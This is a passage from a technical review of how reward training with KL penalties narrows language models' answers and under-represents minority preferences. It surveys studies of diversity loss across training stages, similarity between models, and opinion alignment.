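Reward scores don't show whether maximising them would leave a minority worse off. A group in which everyone mildly prefers coffee can produce the same scores as one in which most people prefer coffee but a few strongly prefer tea, so reward training treats a real minority preference the same way as noise.

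### A bias that comes from the reference model

Choosing β = 1 prevents this sharpening, but it gives the right shares only if the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because coffee appears more often in its training text. Its odds of suggesting coffee are 4 and the labelers' odds of preferring it are 2.33. The trained model's odds are the product, 9.33, so it suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time, although only 70 per cent of people prefer it. If the reference model had favoured tea by 80 to 20, the trained model would suggest coffee only 37 per cent of the time, and the majority's preference would be under-represented instead.

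Xiao and colleagues identified this bias and stress that it persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Earlier critics had mostly blamed the reward model, either because one score can't represent a divided public or because developers had too little data to fit it well. The example has neither problem, so hiring more labelers would not help.

Adjusting β wouldn't help either. A larger β moves coffee's share from 90 per cent towards 80, and a smaller one moves it towards 100, so no value gives 70. If the reference model had given coffee only 60 per cent, a β of about 1.9 would give exactly 70. But another question would need a different β, and developers normally use one value for all requests. They also can't rely on supervised fine-tuning to make the reference model balanced. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that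 fine-tuned models can be less varied or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset.

Another possible fix is to measure the distance from the reference model differently. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL averages ln π_ref(y | x) − ln π(y | x) over the reference model's answers, so the penalty is large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the reference model often gives. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains with a whole family of such measures. In our example, forward KL with β = 1 would give coffee about 89 per cent instead of 90.

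Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence measure matters. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the loss of diversity in reasoning models on reverse KL, which they say concentrates a model on some likely answers at the expense of others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also think the field has neglected this choice. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reverse KL has this effect only when a model is too inflexible to represent the whole target distribution. They think the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards matter more.

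The drinks example partly supports both sides. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, tea's share is 0.02 per cent under reverse KL and about 5.5 per cent under forward KL. Forward KL gives tea a much larger share, but it is still far below 30 per cent.

### What it takes to reach zero

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" only for the extreme form of this bias. They mainly argue that the usual KL penalty itself causes bias, because it ties the model to a reference model that has its own biases. They also consider training without the penalty, in which the model always gives the top-scoring answer, but they call this result "almost trivial". Later papers have sometimes misreported what they said about the cause of collapse. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi attribute to them a theorem that collapse occurs "without KL regularization", but in the introduction they attribute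 mode collapse to KL penalties that are too strong.

All three accounts describe possible outcomes. As β approaches 0, the trained model almost always gives the answer that most labelers prefer. As β becomes very large, the trained model's odds approach the reference model's, so a strong penalty produces collapse only if the reference model had already collapsed. At values in between, a heavily skewed reference model is enough to nearly erase the minority preference. If the reference model suggests coffee 99 per cent of the time, then at β = 1 the trained model suggests tea about once in 230 answers, although 30 per cent of people want tea.

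An answer's share falls to exactly zero only if there is no penalty or the reference model never gives that answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) appears to reach a contrary result, arguing that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse because every answer keeps some probability. That is correct if collapse means a probability of zero, but an answer with a positive probability can still be so rare that no user will ever see it. With a 51–49 split, an even reference model and β = 0.001, the losing answer would appear less than once in a hundred million billion attempts.

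Xiao and colleagues also report extreme reference models in practice. For each request, they had a model generate two answers and compared their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one answer almost all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token had a probability of one half, an answer of 20 tokens would be about a thousand times less likely than one of 10, whatever opinions they expressed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about opinions, especially since a model that rarely produces one particular defence of tea may produce thousands of others.

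### An entropy term in place of the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the model's answers match preferences. Let πᵢ be the probability of answer i and rᵢ its score, and suppose the developers add a bonus R(πᵢ) that depends only on the answer's own probability. They then maximise

Σ πᵢ[rᵢ + R(πᵢ)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best solution, rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) has the same value for every answer. Matching preferences means that πᵢ is proportional to exp(rᵢ), or equivalently that rᵢ equals ln πᵢ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

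R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so one integration gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the total whatever the model does, so developers can drop them. This leaves the objective E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]. The average of −ln π over the model's answers is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With this objective, the model in our two-drink example suggests coffee 70 per cent of the time, whatever the reference model did.

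The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, coffee's share returns to 99.98 per cent, because an entropy term works like a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every answer equal probability. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point. So adding a little entropy to training, as many developers do to encourage exploration, doesn't protect minority preferences.

The remedy failed when applied directly to real text. OPT-1.3B, a small model, had a perplexity of over 2,300 when trained with the entropy term, against about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model spreads its probability across at each step, and at 2,300 the output is gibberish. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading its answers among them, whereas the KL penalty had kept it close to ordinary language.

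A similar problem can affect sensible answers. If a model has ten ways of suggesting coffee and one of suggesting tea, and people prefer each coffee answer to the tea answer by 70 to 30, the rule gives the coffee answers a combined probability of 96 per cent. This happens because the rule matches preferences between individual texts rather than giving each opinion its share.

Xiao and colleagues responded with a conditional version, which uses the entropy term for answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold and the KL penalty for the rest. This restores fluent text but makes the result depend on the reference model again. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the reference model gives coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea 20 per cent. Coffee gets a weight of 0.7 and tea a weight of 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, so tea's share is about 8 per cent. The ordinary KL penalty at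 β = 1 would have given tea 10 per cent. The conditional version therefore helps minority answers that the reference model already gives fairly often, but it can harm those it gives less often. Xiao and colleagues call their way of identifying natural text "somewhat arbitrary".

Tests of this version in 2024 on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B measured the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for pairs of generated answers and the reward model's preferences. The best settings reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B with β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1. The improvement was smaller on Llama-2-7B with β = 0.1, from 1.53 to 1.33.

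In the main Llama test, the method also had the side effects of more than doubling the length of answers and making them less varied, even though it is based on entropy. The measured entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The test compared the language model with a reward model, and no people judged whether minority views were better represented. These results are best read as an early demonstration on models that are now very old.

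### Changing the reward instead

Later proposals keep the penalty and change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues start from a case without disagreement, where two answers are equally correct and both earn a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal trained model has the same odds of giving one answer over the other as the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimal trained model.

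One test of this rewarded a small open model for producing either a 1 or a 2. Across many values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, since the best policy would have kept the original model's proportions of 1s and 2s.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In a simplified model of training without a penalty, they prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

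pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with no reward has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.10 − 0.06, or 0.04, and the more common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

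The two groups propose different corrections. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and use the good answer that the reference model gives most often as an "anchor". Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus β times the difference between the anchor's log-probability and its own under the reference model. If coffee and tea both pass the threshold, the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, and β is 0.1, then coffee's reward stays at 0.85 and tea's rises from 0 to 0.99. The extra reward cancels the reference model's bias, so the trained model suggests each drink half the time.

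With this change, many runs of the experiment with 1s and 2s ended up close to an even split. On creative requests to another small model, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 with a standard algorithm to 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the type of KL penalty. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning hardly changed and stayed below that of the original model. The method also found more usable molecules in a drug-discovery task. When opinions are divided, the method prevents collapse but does not reflect how many people favour each answer. An answer that 5 per cent of people favour gets as much probability as one that 60 per cent favour, provided both pass the threshold. If the threshold is too high, the minority's answer gets no help.

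Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that outcomes gain no advantage just from being common. With training, the probabilities become proportional to the rewards. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good goals, the standard algorithm concentrated on one goal, while theirs reached all of them.

Applying their method to preference scores would require care, because only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 0.85 and 0 would give coffee a 100% share, while the equivalent scores of 100.85 and 100 would give an almost even split. Using exp(r) as the reward would restore the 70–30 split. The developer must also decide which differently worded answers count as the same outcome, which is harder for opinions than for positions on a grid.

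### Raters who favour familiar text

So far, the bias has come from training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the labelers' judgments are biased too, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

plus noise, where r_true is the real value of the answer and α is the strength of the "typicality bias". If α is positive, then of two equally good answers, the one that the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) would be more likely to write gets the higher score.

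The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings, taken from a public dataset in which labelers also rated overall helpfulness. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a pattern, but it may not all be bias. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful.

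Putting this reward into the closed-form solution gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose coffee and tea are equally good and the base model, which here also serves as the reference model, suggests coffee 80 per cent of the time. Without typicality bias, the trained model would keep that share. With α = 0.57, coffee's share rises to 90 per cent at β = 1 and 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1. These numbers are only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

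More data won't remove the bias, since an accurate reward model will reproduce it. The bias also weakens the remedy that Xiao and colleagues proposed. Their entropy term removes the reference model from the penalty, but labelers who favour typical text reintroduce that model's tendencies through the reward scores. For two equally good drinks, preference matching would then give coffee a probability of about 69 per cent instead of 50.

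Zhang and colleagues propose a workaround called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The prompt tells the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numerical probability. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They reason that each kind of request has its own most typical reply. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a spread of jokes closer to what the model learned from its original training text.

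In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. When an open model wrote poems after DPO training, ordinary prompting kept 24 per cent of the base model's diversity and verbalized sampling kept 67 per cent. Diversity increased more in more capable models, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, asking for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The gap was larger for poems, where asking for a list scored 2.07 and verbalized sampling scored 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a prompt that asks for all the answers. On simple questions with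 up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with that prompt and 87 per cent with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

Either kind of prompt shows that reward training hides many answers without deleting them. But users have to know to ask, and the answers they get reflect how often people write them. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Frequency in text is a sensible target for variety, but a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion, because some groups write far more than others.

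### Whether answers should follow opinion

Matching preferences is worthwhile only if an assistant should give answers in proportion to their support. Xiao and colleagues limit this aim to requests that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences.

Matching the spread of opinion needs a limit because, on factual questions, a model that did so would repeat a misconception as often as people hold it. Sharpening the majority's view helps only when the majority is right. If 60 per cent of labelers share a misconception, a model trained with β = 0.1 from a reference model that gives each answer equally often will repeat it 98 per cent of the time. Matching would only reduce this to 60 per cent, so the developer needs a better source of facts.

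For matters of taste, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The decision depends heavily on whether customers favour the vegan dish by 90 to 10 or the meat dish by 80 to 20. A model that recommended each dish in proportion to its popularity would be of little use to a manager who asked once, because with a 90–10 split it would recommend the less popular dish one time in ten, without mentioning the split. The manager needs an estimate of the split, which a model could state in the same words every time. The estimate should also reflect the preferences of the chain's customers, who may have little in common with the labellers.

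Proportional answers make more sense when an assistant suggests things directly to many people, though they please fewer of them than always suggesting the most popular option. If 70 per cent of users prefer coffee, 30 per cent prefer tea, and the assistant can't tell them apart, always suggesting coffee pleases 70 per cent. Suggesting each drink in proportion pleases 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, but tea drinkers get a suitable suggestion 30 per cent of the time instead of never. For a drink, asking the user is better than either policy. The case for proportional suggestions is stronger for books, music or baby names, where millions of identical suggestions could reduce the variety that everyone enjoys.

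On a contested moral question, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, a model that draws answers in proportion to how many people hold each view gives each user one opinion at random. Someone who asked twice might get opposite conclusions, both stated with confidence. Such a model wouldn't push millions of people towards the majority view, as a collapsed model might. But most people would hear only one side, even though the population as a whole would hear the full range of views. That suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a single Overton-pluralistic answer, which sets out the main positions, would better serve someone looking for advice.

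Reward maximisation can produce a balanced answer, depending on what labelers reward. Suppose 40 per cent of them prefer an answer in favour of assisted dying, 30 per cent prefer an answer against it, and both groups rank a balanced answer second. The other 30 per cent like the balanced answer best and are evenly split between the other two. The balanced answer then beats the one in favour by 60 to 40 and the one against by 70 to 30. It gets the highest score, and training with a small β will make the model give it almost every time, so nearly every reader sees both views.

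If no labeler had ranked the balanced answer first, and labelers had split 55–45 in favour, the answer in favour would have scored highest under the Borda count that reward models follow. The same training would have left out the views of the other 45 per cent.

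## Whether trained models have lost diversity, and of what kind

The formulas for reward training describe the result of running one stage to its optimum. Released models go through several stages, most of which stop well short of that, so researchers also have to measure the models' outputs. They usually give a model the same request many times and compare the answers. This detects output diversity loss easily, but preference collapse is harder to detect, because a narrower range of answers could mean that a minority's view has vanished or only that the model makes fewer mistakes.

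### Which stage of training reduces variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models. Olmo 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so outsiders can see what each stage did. The paper tests 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters.

One copy is the base model. Three come from a training line called Think, whose developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked answers from two "teacher" models, then applied DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Another three come from a line called Instruct, which used the same kinds of stages but drew examples from a wider range of sources. For the last six, called RL-Zero, the developers applied only reinforcement learning to the base model.

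Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summarising, story writing and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The diversity score is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over the 120 pairs of answers to each prompt. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

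| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Here, training the model to copy examples reduced diversity more than preference training did, although critics usually blame preference training for the sameness of AI answers. In the Think line, copying examples accounts for nearly all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the examples came from only two teachers with similar answers, and the model learned to reproduce that narrow range.

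The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because fine-tuning in that line started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Fine-tuning on new examples from more varied sources raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. DPO then lowered it by 23 percentage points, more than a third of what remained. So DPO can substantially reduce diversity when a model still has it, and it removed little in the Think line partly because little was left. Karouzos and colleagues list earlier studies that attributed the loss in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to fine-tuning. Both findings could be right for the models tested.

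The two lines differ in their starting points as well as their data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The comparison also covers only one family of fairly small models. A GPT model judged some of the Instruct pairs used for DPO, so the preferences in the training data were not a sample of public opinion. The study shows what the DPO step did to Olmo 3, and a developer who used human labelers might get a different result.

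RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity even though it was trained without a KL penalty, which should in theory end with a single top-scoring answer. Presumably its training stopped long before that point. Its rewards also gave many kinds of answer the same score. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while the version rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88 per cent. But RL-Zero models are much less capable than the finished Think model. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

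Think models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and doing so might have pushed them towards one conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models answer without it. Accuracy fell, by 32 percentage points on the hardest mathematics, but the answers remained about as similar as before. The similarity therefore came from what the models had learned in training.

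### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model that solves a sum correctly 16 times gives more similar answers than one that makes eight different mistakes, and that loss of diversity is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first across all answers and then across only the correct ones, to find out how much of the decline was of this kind. Suppose training reduces the score for all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and the score for correct answers from 0.22 to 0.10. The drop among correct answers is 0.12, or 60 per cent of the total drop of 0.20. That 60 per cent is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

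| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

So the claim that training merely removes bad answers is nearly right for one programming test and mostly wrong for instructions. Even the low figure for programming depends on the measure used. Think's correct programs were noticeably more alike than the base model's when compared by structure instead of by the meaning of their text.

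Narrowing among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. On the school mathematics problems, voting among 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but its answers were also too similar for voting to add much. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

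The trade-off was different for stories, where the finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63 per cent of the base model's diversity in meaning, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more alike in meaning.

The largest losses were on questions where values matter. On PRISM, a set of conversations with chatbots that covers many contested topics, Think's diversity fell by 78 per cent. Such questions have no answer key, so the method that separated errors from narrowing in mathematics doesn't work here. Some of the missing answers were surely rambling or irrelevant, as base models' answers often are, but others may have expressed views that people hold.

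Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure differences in position more directly by having another program judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. Think's answers on PRISM contradicted each other more often than they agreed, despite their similar phrasing, while Instruct's did not. This might mean that Think kept a range of positions and Instruct lost it. But incoherent answers can also contradict each other, and a model that explains both sides of an argument every time will rarely contradict itself. The researchers say they can detect when a model's answers narrow, but not which perspectives have been lost.

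### Whether different companies' models agree

Switching from a repetitive assistant to another helps only if the two differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that assistants differ much less than one would hope. They collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as requests for ideas or creative writing, and had more than 70 models each answer a selection of them, 50 times per request.

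Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues did. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers. For each request, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, and the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. They called the pattern a "hivemind" and warned that people who rely on such models may gradually come to think alike.

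Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score well above 0.1, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. A fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

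Schaeffer and colleagues obtained many of the original answers from Jiang's team and used two methods to find pairs with different main ideas. For 15 requests, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer. For all 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, so a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share the same main idea.

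This weakens the original evidence but does not remove it. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The true difference could be larger, because the different-idea pairs also came from AI models and may share a style that makes them look alike.

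### The river and the weaver

The two teams also disagree about the example that made the original paper well known. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, using answers from 15 mostly newer models and 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the newer answers and 90.2 per cent of the older ones. Weaving appeared in 3.3 per cent of the older answers, and the rest of those used many different comparisons, such as a thief, a fire or a train.

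The correction is fair, but it gives little reason to think the answers are varied, because a set of answers in which nine out of ten use the same idea is at least as narrow as a set split between two ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this, but they think the shape of the distribution matters for the remedy, because a model that occasionally produces other metaphors by default can probably be prompted to produce more of them. They also found that time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried, so the example makes models look more uniform than they usually are.

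The researchers tried five new wordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and about twice as many answers were too unclear to classify. Better prompts seem useful for making models repeat their most common idea less often, but there is little evidence here that they produce many new ones.

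Newer models had not become more varied by the original measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from early 2026, and found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and most people asked for one might well choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but suspected that most of their participants had used a language model to write them, and left the results out. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but one may still exist.

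Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a few weeks after this critique. They reworded the description of the time metaphors and softened the conclusion that developers would have to solve the problem in training. They also conceded that embeddings may not capture all the creative variation in the answers. They kept the name and the main claim, that models repeat themselves and resemble each other.

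### What the raters add

Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the models with their base versions, and they say their study doesn't establish what causes the sameness. Shared training text could produce it before any preference training begins. The researchers did collect some evidence about how reward models might contribute.

Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each item. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers. The raters often disagreed, and many quite different answers had similar average ratings. Scores from six leading reward models matched these averages less well for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. If a reward model gives clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason, and a small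 β can make that preference extreme.

Some of the decline in match would happen with any scorer, though. When all the answers have nearly the same average rating, there is little difference to predict, and more of it comes from chance differences between raters. The researchers also didn't train a model on these scores, so they didn't test whether reward models lead to repetitive answers, though the link is plausible.

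### Several views in one answer

All the measurements so far compare one answer with another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this misses variety that has moved inside individual answers. Suppose a base model says "yes" three times and "no" twice, while the trained model says "there is a case for both" all five times. The trained model's answers are more alike, but each reader learns more.

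They tested this on Llama 2, comparing the 7-billion-parameter base version with the chat version. They used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended requests for advice or opinions. Each model answered each one five times. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared about twice as many words with each other as the base model's did. The chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words to the base model's 37.

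GPT-4 then classified each answer to the controversial questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model shifted strongly towards "both". For the open-ended requests, the researchers checked whether the chat model's answer covered what the base model had said. When it didn't, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. They conclude that training mostly removed poor content and gathered the useful parts into a single answer. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model became less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

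Lake and colleagues also got part of this effect without further training. When they put a few examples of good assistant answers in the base model's prompt, its answers became longer, more helpful and more alike. Some loss of variety therefore seems to come with acting as an assistant, however the model learned to do it.

Evidence from newer models supports this account only in part. Karouzos and colleagues address it and conclude that error removal and harmful narrowing both occur, in proportions that depend on the task. On contested topics, they found that Instruct's answers became alike and stopped contradicting each other. This fits a shift towards "both" answers, but it would fit a model that always takes the same side equally well.

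Schaeffer and colleagues' time metaphors give more direct evidence. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 things to which models compared time appeared only in these answers. But only five of the 15 models gave such answers. One did so 86 per cent of the time, and none of OpenAI's five models ever did. At least when asked for one metaphor, some companies' models evidently put variety inside a single answer and others don't.

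Using a language model to count the views in an answer is also risky. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) mixed arguments about controversial topics into single paragraphs and asked models to count the distinct opinions, and the models tended to count too many. GPT-4 had an easier task in the Llama study, because it only had to recognise whether an answer presented both sides, but a judge that overcounts could still mistake two phrasings of one view for balance.

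### What models answer in opinion polls

Polls can be used to test values directly because they show how many people hold each view. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the probability the models assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the population as a whole and in 60 demographic groups.

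On their scale, 1 is a perfect match. According to *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a news summary of the work, the average demographic group scored 0.949 against the general population, and even the least typical group scored 0.865. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791, and text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, scored 0.7. The trained models' opinions were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003 tended to give only a group's dominant view. For example, its answers put approval of Joe Biden above 99 per cent, a level not found in any large group of Americans.

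That last result looks like preference collapse in the strict sense, since the model assigned almost no probability to an opinion that millions of people held. It remains the clearest evidence of its kind, but it concerns models that OpenAI withdrew long ago. The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, because text-davinci-003 had both.

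Later work raised doubts about what such surveys measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The same model might therefore seem to think like a Brazilian or a Japanese person depending on the format a study used.

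Leaving out an option had an even larger effect, as it had for people in the dispute over Moral Machine. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

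A tendency towards neutral answers might also explain a finding in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025). Models asked to represent different countries' values gave very similar answers, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. This could mean the models have lost the differences between cultures, or that they default to the midpoint when uncertain.

Khan and colleagues' work mainly counts against claims, based on a single wording, that a model holds one culture's values. They accept that answers may be stable in some narrow cases, and they don't conclude that surveys of models are worthless. Their study doesn't overturn the earlier result on text-davinci-003, which they didn't retest. They also didn't compare base models with trained ones, and in most of their tests they recorded each model's most likely answer, which can't show how widely its answers vary.

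### Which topics disappear

Counting the topics models raise in their own words avoids some of the problems with multiple-choice questions. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models to describe, in a sentence, the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis. They used 64 variants of this request, and gave each one 50 times to the base and trained versions of models from eight open families, and to four fast, inexpensive models from leading companies. A language model extracted the key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, checking part of the work by hand.

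Trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than base models did. For the larger trained models, the odds of mentioning it were about 45 times those for the small base models. At that ratio, if a small base model mentioned it in 30 per cent of its answers, a larger trained model would do so in about 95 per cent. Trained models less often mentioned political and social approaches or alternatives to the present economic system. For instance, a base version of Google's Gemma 2 called climate change a problem of social and economic justice, while the trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

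The researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness. Training made models more likely to suggest worker retraining and a universal basic income, and much less likely to suggest pension reform or changes to how landlords operate. Since a universal basic income would be a large change to the economy, the models weren't simply avoiding radical ideas.

Not all companies' models lose the same topics. Nuclear power became rarer in the trained open models, but the four models from leading companies mentioned it often. When the researchers had these four brainstorm a varied list before answering, some neglected topics returned, though political and economic change remained rare. A model built for climate questions stayed closest to the base models' range of topics.

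This is better evidence about values than a similarity score, because it shows which solutions became rare. But the base model is a questionable standard, since it may not mention each solution as often as it deserves. The trained models may also have followed the instructions better. Someone who asks for the best concrete solution probably wants a technology or a policy, and a call for social transformation is neither very concrete nor easy to fit into a sentence. Peter and colleagues compared the versions companies released, so they can't tell whether preference training, imitation of example answers or some other part of post-training caused the difference.

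The one-sentence limit also rules out answers that present several positions together, as Lake and colleagues found Llama 2 doing. A model allowed a page might well discuss economic reform after renewable energy. The results show which solutions trained models put first. Running the same prompts without the limit would show whether the other solutions are missing or only mentioned later.

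## Whether a model can still express views it was not trained to favour

A user who asks for the best response to climate change and reads about renewable energy can still ask for the case for economic reform. If the model then makes that case well, its narrow default has only meant one extra request for the user. Defenders of preference training can therefore argue that studies of default answers exaggerate the harm, because steerability matters more than the default.

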